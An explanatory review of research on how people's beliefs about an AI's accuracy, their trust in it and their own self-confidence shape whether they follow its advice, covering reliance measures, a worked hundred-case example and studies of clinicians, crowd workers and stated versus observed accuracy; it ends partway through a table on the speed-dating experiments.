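# How beliefs about an AI's accuracy, trust in it and its perceived usefulness shape whether people follow its advice

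## What it means to follow an AI's advice, and how it is measured

AI systems advise people on medical scans, loan applications, sales forecasts, court cases and personal problems. Some of that advice is wrong, and the people who receive it rarely know how often or when. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction use the word *reliance* to mean adopting the advice, in whole or in part, in the final decision. They study how reliance depends on what people believe about the system, and whether it matches how well the system performs.

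Much of what researchers know comes from one kind of experiment. In the online version described in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), volunteers read the ages of two people who had met at a speed-dating event, what one of them valued in a partner, and how that person had rated the other. Each volunteer predicted whether that person wanted a second date, then saw a machine-learning model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep or change their answer. Each volunteer did this forty times. Because the events were real, the researchers knew the true outcomes and could check whether the first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were correct.

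Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor provides the advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, which came from research on advice-taking unrelated to AI. Researchers need the judge's first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI was persuaded or already held that view.

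Some experiments skip the first answer, so people see the case and the advice together and decide once. This is closer to how many people get AI advice at work, and they don't commit to an early answer that they may then feel bound to defend. But researchers then have to infer reliance by comparing them with a control group that had no AI. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI's answer on a case, and only 25% of the people who saw that answer do. The advice has then moved 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes reliance this way for one-step data, case by case, and averages separately over right and wrong advice. It sets the rate to zero where the whole control group already agreed with the AI, and also where people moved away from the advice. The measure is fairly rough because it describes a group rather than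 individuals, and two people who move in opposite directions cancel out.

### Beliefs, trust and reliance

These experiments need to distinguish several things that people conflate in everyday speech. *Perceived accuracy* is a person's own estimate of how often the system is right. *Perceived usefulness* is the belief that the system improves one's work or saves effort. The two can differ. An AI that is right nine times in ten may be of little use to someone who would have got those nine cases right anyway, and one with mediocre accuracy may still save an hour of typing. *Trust* is an attitude towards the system, while *reliance* is behaviour.

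The usual source for the last distinction is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that predates the current generation of AI and covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They placed it in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

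Circumstances often prevent people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether operators use it. This is why trust is often said to be something that "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

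People can follow advice from a system they distrust or reject advice from one they trust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a risk-scoring system after a bad experience but still bases a sentence on it, because there is no alternative or because doing so shifts the responsibility. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone can trust an advisor in general and still decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

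Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by the choices people make. To measure trust, Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. But papers do not always use the terms consistently. Yin and colleagues presented two purely behavioural measures as measures of trust, so a paper with "trust" in its title may be largely about reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trusting from acting, but it describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which Lee and See would have classed as an intention.

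*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) separately measured people's belief in a model's accuracy, agreement, switching and self-reported trust. One of its manipulations clearly changed people's belief in the model's accuracy but not their reported trust.

Lee and See also supplied the idea of *trust calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Even a person who knows that a system is right 80% of the time, and trusts it to exactly that degree, doesn't know which 20% of its advice to reject. Acting well on single cases requires *appropriate reliance*, which means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state the ideal as following a recommendation if and only if it is correct.

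Whether anyone could follow that rule depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot. If all the errors are random, a person's best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never to follow it if it is less accurate.

### The measures, worked on one hundred cases

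In a hypothetical example, a user judges 100 cases with two possible answers each. Working alone, the user is right on 70 and the AI on 80. Since there are only two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, and the user then keeps their first answer. They disagree in the other 38 cases, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 22 of them.

| First answer and advice | Cases | User switches in | Final answer right | Final answer matches the AI |
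|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the user right | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 78 | 84 |

The final accuracy is 78%. Researchers would describe the same behaviour with any of the following figures.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI, out of all cases | 84/100 = 84% |
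| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of cases of first disagreement | 22/38 = 58% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice, out of cases where only the AI was right | 15/24 = 62.5% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice, out of cases where only the user was right | 7/14 = 50% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 13/20 = 65% |
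| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 9/80 = 11% |

The agreement fraction is the easiest of these measures to collect, because it needs no first answer, but it is the most misleading. It can make a user who accepts a lot of bad advice look sensible, as when a user matches an AI that is right 80% of the time on 84 of 100 answers. Here, 62 of the 84 matches existed before the advice appeared, and 13 were on wrong answers, so the user accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers.

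The switch fraction, which Yin and colleagues defined alongside the agreement fraction, leaves out cases where the person's initial answer already matched the AI's. The two measures can differ widely, and the agreement fraction alone can make people look far more compliant. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, reports both for the same people. On one task, in a condition where the three AIs were divided, the agreement fraction averaged 0.70 and the switch fraction 0.28.

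However, agreement and the switch fraction count a switch the same way whether it corrects an error or creates one. If all 22 switches in the running example fell among the 24 cases where only the AI was right, final accuracy would rise to 92%. If 14 fell where only the user was right and 8 where only the AI was right, it would drop to 64%. Agreement would still be 84% and the switch fraction 22/38. A user with perfect discrimination, who switched in all 24 cases where only the AI was right and in none of the 14 where only the user was right, would be right on 94 cases and agree with the AI on 86. Compared with the original user, accuracy would be sixteen points higher and agreement two points higher.

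Schemmer and colleagues address this problem with two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They deliberately exclude cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, because if the final answer is also the same, there is no objective way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between cases where the AI's advice leads someone to abandon a correct answer and cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

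Their own experiment shows why the two measures need to be read together. About 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that the researchers had selected to be wrong half the time. In the group that got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. So people who started with a wrong answer switched to right advice about 30% of the time, and people who started with a right answer switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time. This suggests that they were reluctant to switch at all and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. The group's accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

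Neither rate is very informative alone, because discrimination shows in the gap between how often users switch to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice. In the running example, the rates are 62.5% and 50%, which indicates some skill, but not much. A user who had adopted every answer the AI gave would have scored higher, at 80%. The pair therefore falls short of synergy, which means the human and the AI together doing better than the better of the two alone.

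Raw counts of overrides also need careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to create an error as to correct one. The reported shares imply that roughly three quarters of the advice was right, so overriding at random would have rejected right advice about three times as often as wrong advice. People therefore did better than chance at choosing what to override, but they overrode too often for the skill they had.

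None of this carries over directly to numerical judgements such as a forecast or a price, where people can move part of the way. Here the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first forecasts 40, sees the AI's forecast of 60 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person fully adopted it. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. In decisions between two options, the weight can only be 0 or 1. The weight is undefined when the first answer already matches the advice.

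The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because dividing a small revision by a tiny gap can give a very large weight. Researchers trim the data to deal with this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out cases where the advice was less than five units from the initial forecast and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting average weight is 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Fitting one weight to the pooled forecasts from the same single-advisor rounds gives 0.55 for both. The two sources look about equally influential under either method, but the advice gets less than half the weight under the first and more than half under the second. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the revision improved the estimate.

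### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

These conventions are not settled. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to the end of 2025 and found 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty used the two-step design, at least in part. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 10 reported relative AI reliance, eight reported the agreement fraction and eight reported the switch fraction. Over-reliance was reported more often than under-reliance, in 13 experiments compared with eight.

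Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies into three views. Ten follow what they call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Ten follow the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person's initial answer differed from the advice. The remaining two follow a dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to assess whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

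The definitions differ in how they classify the same cases. In the running example, the six cases where the user and the AI were both wrong are over-reliance on the traditional view, fall outside the measure on the appropriateness view, and are "detrimental reliance" on the dominance view. The 15 cases where the user gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one are appropriate reliance on the traditional view. On the dominance view they are "beneficial over-reliance", although most of the literature uses "over-reliance" to mean an error.

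Denominators also vary. The user in the running example accepted 13 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, an over-reliance rate of 65%. The rate is 50% (7 of 14) if we count only cases where the user's initial answer was right. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI, which gives 18% (7 of 38). Under-reliance likewise ranges from 11% (9 of 80) through 24% (9 of 38) to 37.5% (9 of 24), depending on the denominator. Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless they use the same denominator.

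The six shared errors count as much as any others when judging the quality of the outcome. Schemmer and colleagues have good reason to exclude them when measuring the influence of the advice, since the user would have been wrong anyway, but excluding them probably goes a little too far. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points to earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. An AI that confirms a mistake may stop someone from catching it on a second look, and a measure limited to disagreements can't capture that effect.

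Every measure here except agreement, switching and the weight of advice needs a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes that personal and moral advice may not have one, and Raees and Papangelis make the same point about much of what generative AI produces. If somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, a researcher can record whether the advice changed their mind. To call that change over-reliance, the researcher would also need a standard for judging the decision, which the experiments on dating and hotel reviews already had.

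### Agreement and influence among clinicians

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks unrelated to their expertise. Professionals might behave differently. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied many measures to four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final diagnosis. All four used past cases in online questionnaires, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

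| Task | Participants | Final answer matched the AI | Changed their answer | Changed it to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 7% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 19% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 3% |

The last two columns are shares of all cases. Campagner and colleagues call the final one a switch fraction, but their formula would give the running example 22/100, not 22/38, so these percentages can't be compared with the switch fractions from other experiments. Clinicians ended up agreeing with the AI in more than 70% of cases on every task, but on three of the four tasks they changed their answers in a tenth of cases or fewer, so most of the agreement was there from the start.

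The MRI readers are the extreme case. Twelve radiologists judged 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. On their own, they were right 79% of the time. Campagner and colleagues divide the odds that a reader kept a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds that the reader gave it up. The ratio was 6.94, whereas in the running example it would be about 0.56. To measure how often readers were misled, they divide the odds of abandoning a right answer after wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. That ratio was only 0.02. These radiologists almost never gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but they also seldom gave up an incorrect one when it was right.

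Campagner and colleagues also compute an influence index, which measures how much a person's agreement with the AI rises between the first and the final answer, corrected for chance agreement. The index was 0.00 for the MRI readers as a whole but ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 for subgroups of them, so it is safer to conclude that the AI had very little influence than that it had none. The X-ray readers had the highest index, 0.27, based on 84 diagnoses by seven orthopaedists who each read twelve images. They changed about twenty of those diagnoses.

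The same framework also has a score for appropriate reliance, which was 0.51 across the four experiments and 0.28 for MRI. It uses changes in confidence to include the cases of initial agreement that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence rises afterwards. When both are wrong and the clinician keeps the answer, it counts only if confidence falls. This is a clever use of information that the other measures discard, but it is a harsh standard for experts. A radiologist who was right, agreed with the AI and was already certain cannot become more confident, so the case lowers the score. This may partly explain the low MRI figure, so the small number of changed diagnoses is firmer evidence that the radiologists gave their own judgement far more weight than that of an AI of about equal accuracy.

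## How people weigh the AI against their own judgement

The radiologists lost little accuracy on average by keeping their own diagnoses, because the AI was hardly more accurate than they were. Advice can change an answer only when the person and the AI disagree. A person who knows how accurate both are can then work out which is more likely to be right.

Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right with probability p, the person is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the person gets wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right in a share p(1 − q) of all cases, and the person alone in a share q(1 − p). In a disagreement, therefore,

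chance that the AI is right = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, the two shares are 0.24 and 0.14, and the result is 0.63. The two shares correspond to the 24 and 14 cases in the running example, so the user in that example should have switched in all 38 disagreements.

Suppose the same user believes the AI is right only 60% of the time. The formula then puts the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement at 0.18/0.46, or 0.39, so the user always keeps their own answer. That answer is actually right in only 37% of disagreements, and the user's accuracy stays at 70%, ten percentage points below the AI's alone. Overrating oneself has the same effect. A user who knows that the AI is 80% accurate but believes their own accuracy is 85% gets 0.41 and also never switches.

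The result is above one half exactly when p is greater than q, so the rule is to follow whichever of the two is more accurate. The user's estimates only need to put the two in the right order. A user who is right 70% of the time should act the same way whether they think the AI is right 72% or 95% of the time. The rule also requires following the more accurate of the two in every disagreement, which people rarely do. Someone who instead follows the AI in a random 63% of disagreements, because it is right in 63% of them, will be right in only 53%.

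### What the rule assumes

The errors of people and AI systems usually overlap, but this doesn't change which of the two to follow. The cases that only the AI gets right always outnumber the cases that only the person gets right by p − q, which is ten in a hundred here. If both were right on 62 cases instead of 56, they would disagree on 26 cases instead of 38, and the AI would be right in 18 of those 26, or 69%. However, the overlap makes agreement less informative. An answer that both give is right 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but 84% of the time in the overlapping case. A person who assumes independence will therefore be too reassured when the AI agrees with them.

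*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that on questions about AI safety, the majority answer of three human raters was right 62.5% of the time and an AI model was right 65.3% of the time. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of the questions, compared with about 22% if their errors had been independent. These figures imply that when only one side was right, it was the AI 55% of the time. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that human and language-model errors are correlated, strongly so in forecasting. Its attempts to prompt the models into making different mistakes mostly failed.

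Overlap between a person's evidence and the AI's can do more harm when people combine strengths of evidence than when they choose between two answers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who weights their own evidence and the AI's and adds them up. If both rest partly on the same facts but the worker treats them as independent, those facts count twice, and a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate. This can happen to a worker who gives the AI's evidence full weight once they already have more than half of that evidence.

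Real users seem to give the AI's advice far less than full weight. From data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, Kong and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.285, where 1 would be rational. At that weight, a stronger AI becomes harmful only if the overlap exceeds about 86%, so too little trust partly protects people from double counting. But it also keeps them from benefiting fully from the AI. The AI raised accuracy by 21 points, and a simulated user with the right amount of trust gained about 2.6 points more with GPT-4o but almost nothing with Llama. The estimate of trust is fairly precise, but there was too little overlap in the data to tell much about whether people noticed it.

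When one kind of error is worse than the other, a doctor should sometimes follow the judgement that is less likely to be right. Suppose a missed cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm, sick and healthy patients are equally common, and the doctor's accuracy is the same for both groups, as is the AI's. A doctor who thinks the AI is right in only 39% of disagreements should still accept its alarms, because 0.39 × 2 is more than 0.61. A doctor who knows the AI is right in 63% of disagreements should still stick to their own alarm when the AI gives the all-clear, because 0.37 × 2 is more than 0.63.

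The formula also treats all cases alike, but people feel surer of some answers than of others. If their confidence is accurate, they should use their confidence in the particular answer in place of q. They would then follow an AI that is right 80% of the time only when they are less than 80% sure of their own answer. This can lead to more correct answers than always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall, but only for people who can tell when they are likely to be right.

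### Whether people make the comparison

Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, designed a task in which whether to follow an algorithm depends on the case. Students watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting left or right. The researchers told them that an algorithm would be right 70% of the time, on easy and hard displays alike. Working alone, the students got about 95% of the easy displays right and about 52% of the hard ones, hardly better than guessing. When a student and the algorithm disagree, the formula gives the algorithm an 11% chance of being right on easy displays and a 68% chance on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, a student who followed the algorithm only on the hard displays would have scored about 82%, compared with 70% for always following it and about 73% for never following it.

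In one experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait a second to see an algorithm's recommendation. They asked for it on 8% of easy trials and on 30% to 40% of hard ones, depending on whether they had practised on hard displays beforehand. They still asked too rarely on the hard displays, where their accuracy was 61%, nine percentage points below what they would have achieved by following the algorithm.

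Liang and colleagues then tested another 65 students and told about half of them that using the algorithm for the hard displays would get 70% of them right. These students asked for the algorithm's answer on 56% of hard trials, compared with 47% for students who weren't told this, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who asked on a hard trial usually accepted the answer, so most of the missed benefit came from not asking.

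The students knew how accurate the algorithm was, so ignorance of its accuracy probably doesn't explain their choices. Liang and colleagues suggest that some wanted to practise and that others were testing the algorithm, since a few requests came on easy trials where nobody needed help. Showing students their own scores didn't reliably help. Among those who had practised only on easy displays, students who saw their scores after each block asked for advice on 15% of trials, compared with 24% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were following their own improvement. Students could earn at most five Australian dollars, so they had little to lose by experimenting, and people with more at stake might defer more.

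Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment with a similar result. In 1986, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people a simple rule for guessing which students had graduated with honours. They told one group that the rule was right 70% of the time and that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. Yin and colleagues also found that people's reliance on a model depends on how its observed score compares with their own. But people seem to defer only when the AI is clearly better than they are, and even then only part of the time.

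### Knowing one's own accuracy

To make this comparison, people have to estimate q, and most estimate it too high. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two thirds of them also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

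Working alone, 79.5% of the participants were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of them. Seeing its estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had its help would have done better by copying its estimates.

Caplin and colleagues measured *calibration*, or how close a person's average confidence is to their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from the AI, a fifth of the average gain. People with low ability who knew it gained most, nearly ten points. The more confident participants lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and the less confident on those where it was wrong, as one would expect if the two groups misjudged q in opposite directions.

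This matters for inequality because the least able participants were also among the worst calibrated. Caplin and colleagues measured the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Scenario | Gap, in percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Actual beliefs, no AI | 5.84 | – |
| Actual beliefs, with AI | 3.86 | 34% |
| Perfect calibration, no AI | 5.80 | about 1% |
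| Perfect calibration, with AI | 2.30 | 61% |

Removing miscalibration would therefore nearly double the AI's effect on inequality, while doing almost nothing for people who work alone. But the last two rows are calculated from a fitted regression, and the experiment didn't correct anyone's beliefs. People who judge themselves well may also use advice better for other reasons, although adding reasoning test scores barely changed the estimate. The calculation also assumes the trend continues in a straight line to perfect calibration. The 61% is therefore a rough projection, though the direction of the effect is well supported.

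Correcting people's view of their own ability can also make them use AI advice less well. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than others did. The researchers tried a tutorial that showed participants how wrong their self-assessments were. Participants who had underestimated themselves and then corrected the error relied on the AI less appropriately and performed worse. The formula doesn't explain this, since an accurate belief can't put p and q in the wrong order. But if the AI is more accurate than they are, people who become gradually less likely to switch to its answer as their confidence grows will lose accuracy when they start to think better of themselves.

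The advice also changes how confident people are in their own answers. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports that people's confidence fell when the AI disagreed with them, and that they could be more confident after adopting its answer than after keeping their own.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured these shifts using the same kind of photographs. They collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, with each pair recorded before and after an AI said only whether the person pictured was more likely over or under 21. By Bayes' rule, contrary advice that is right 70% of the time should lower someone's confidence from 95% to 89%, or from 60% to 39%. Participants instead moved furthest when the advice contradicted a near-certain belief, and less when they had been unsure. About half of the participants knew the AI's accuracy and how often it gave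 each recommendation, and they showed the same pattern.

Some of this may be sensible. Someone who says they are 95% sure, but suspects that such judgements are right only 75% of the time, has good reason to revise their view a lot. Either way, the result suggests that stated confidence poorly predicts how firmly someone will hold on to a view.

### General beliefs and single cases

People also have to apply their beliefs about accuracy to the case in front of them. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) asked 240 people how well they and an AI could guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of twelve people. For each one, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case and decided whether to hand it to the AI. They didn't see the AI's answers or get any feedback, so they could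 rely only on their beliefs.

People's general beliefs about their own ability and the AI's were strongly linked to their ratings on single cases. People who rated their own general ability ten points higher rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on single cases, and the figure for the AI was 4.7 points. Giving people information about the data together with information about the AI's performance weakened this link for the AI but not for themselves. Participants also varied their ratings of themselves from case to case more than their ratings of the AI. They seem to have seen the AI's performance as fairly uniform and their own as better on some cases than others.

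Without any extra information, participants rated the AI at 65% on average in general but 75% on single cases, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". That label is doubtful because the AI was right 77% of the time, so the case ratings were, if anything, closer to its real accuracy. Some of the gap may also come from the change of scale, since participants gave the general rating by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and the case ratings on a slider from 0% to 100%.

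The effect on delegation is clearer. When people rated themselves ten points higher on a case than they did in general, the odds that they would hand it to the AI fell by about 26%. When they rated the AI ten points higher than they did in general, those odds rose by only about 12%. Delegation therefore depended more on how people rated themselves than on how they rated the AI. Both effects were larger, and much closer in size, among participants who had seen how accurate the AI was on different groups of people.

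The same changes in belief had far smaller effects on whether the final answer was right. A self-rating ten points higher lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5%, while an AI rating ten points higher raised them by under 2%, an increase that could be due to chance. Spitzer and Holstein see this as a sign that people delegate for the wrong reasons, but some of the difference arises because delegating can change accuracy only so much. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, going from never delegating to always delegating adds only ten points of accuracy. The direction of the self-rating effect is better evidence for their view. If people could tell which cases suited them, higher self-ratings should have gone with more correct answers, but they went with slightly fewer.

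### Users about as accurate as the AI

The comparison is least useful when p and q are close. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 volunteers from a citizen-science project who watched videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. They judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The third column below shows the formula's result for each group's average.

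| Group | Accuracy alone | AI's expected share of disagreements | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 low performers | 51% | 74% | 67% |
| 33 mid-performers | 68% | 59% | 74% |
| 9 high performers | 88% | 29% | 88% |

Fifteen of the low performers improved and none got worse. The high performers' accuracy stayed the same, well above the AI's, so they must have rejected most of its bad advice. Of the mid-performers, 20 improved, 11 got worse and two stayed the same. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that the effect of the AI's advice, whether helpful or harmful, varies most among users whose accuracy is similar to the AI's.

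That is plausible, since these users could expect the AI to be right in little more than half of their disagreements with it, so they had to choose well when to follow it. But on a test of 40 videos, luck alone shifts a single score by about seven points and the difference between two scores by about ten. Even if every mid-performer had truly improved by the group's average of six points, about a quarter would still have scored lower the second time, and in fact a third did. Six mid-performers said they ignored the AI altogether, and four of them scored lower the second time. If they did ignore it, its advice can't have caused the drop.

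Volunteers whose accuracy improved were more likely to rate the AI's performance above their own than those whose accuracy fell. Of the 30 improvers who filled in the final survey, 16 rated the AI above themselves and three below. Of the 11 whose accuracy fell, one rated it above and five below. This fits the rule, but weaker volunteers had both more reason to rate the AI above themselves and more room to improve, so differences in skill could produce much of the pattern. The volunteers also gave these ratings after they had made their choices in the test.

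*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, found that among teams answering quiz questions with AI help, middling teams had the best balance between missing good advice and accepting bad advice. Strong teams tended to reject too much advice, and weak teams tended to accept too much. So users of middling skill don't always fare worst, and their results may depend on whether they can tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

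### Confidence when the advice is a text

When generative AI writes a plan or a draft, the result has no obvious probability of being right, but people still seem to weigh their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and let them request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. Participants requested it for 81% of the events. The odds of a request were about five times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about as much when self-confidence was one standard deviation lower.

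Confidence had much less influence on how people used the advice once they had it. More than half of the plans written with advice scored above 80% for similarity to that advice. People who were less sure of themselves stayed closer to the text, but a difference of one standard deviation in confidence changed the similarity score by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main decision was whether to ask for advice, and most people who asked kept much of what they got.

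The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. That step appeared in 30% of the plans written without help and 15% of those written with it. People who ask for help may already be worse planners, so Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Plans written with advice contained 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for those written without it. The advice made people less likely to think of what it had left out, but it improved their plans overall, which covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% without advice. However, GPT-4 did the scoring and may have favoured text like its own.

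Receiving advice also raised people's confidence in the AI, even though they had no way to check whether their plans were good. Colombatto and colleagues report that advice raised people's confidence in themselves too, but the evidence is weak. Average self-confidence did not differ between the two groups, and the claim depends on a marginal result about how closely people's ratings before and after the task matched. Neither kind of confidence carried over measurably to a later event that everyone planned without help.

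## What a stated accuracy figure does to trust and reliance

People need some idea of how often an AI is right to weigh its answer against their own, and the easiest way to get one is to be told a number. *Stated accuracy* is the share of correct answers that a developer or researcher says the system achieved in earlier tests. *Observed accuracy* is the share it gets right on the cases where users see its answer and learn the result. The two often differ, and Yin and colleagues tested how each affects reliance in their 2019 speed-dating experiments.

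### The speed-dating experiments

The first experiment had 1,994 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some got no information about the model's accuracy. The rest read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw this figure again next to every prediction. Everyone judged the same forty dates and saw the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from the figure. After the first twenty dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% in every group.

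Before that screen appeared, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Switching rates hardly differed between the 90% and 95% groups, or among the other three.

Yin and colleagues express the size of the effect as *eta squared*, the share of all the variation in an outcome that goes with the group people are in:

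eta squared = variation between the group averages / total variation between people

Eta squared is the variation between groups divided by the total variation, both measured as sums of squared distances from the overall average. A value of 0 means that all groups had the same average, and 1 means that everyone within a group behaved identically. The stated accuracy figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in the switch fraction before the feedback screen (eta squared = 0.061) and 1.4% after it (0.014). The rest came from other sources, such as differences in how readily people changed their minds.

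Eta squared fell by about three quarters, but because it is based on squared distances, the gaps between the group averages shrank by only about half if the overall spread stayed about the same. The stated figure still mattered after people had seen the model's score, but only larger differences between stated figures had a detectable effect, mostly those between 60% and the two highest figures. The effect on self-reported trust also shrank, with eta squared falling from 0.049 to 0.008.

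Half of the groups earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4, on top of a flat payment of $1.50. The bonus made no detectable difference to reliance or trust. This suggests that people in the groups without the bonus weren't simply careless, but we can't infer much from it about a doctor or a judge, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

### After a good or a poor showing

A second experiment, with 757 people and no bonuses, tested whether the result depended on the observed score of 80%. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, combined each stated accuracy (50% or 90%) with each observed accuracy (55%, 80% or 100%). In this one, all participants saw the same predictions for the last twenty dates, so Yin and colleagues could directly compare the effects of different observed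 scores.

| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Did the stated figure affect switching after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 2 | 60%, 90% | 55% | Not detectably |
| 2 | 60%, 90% | 100% | Yes |
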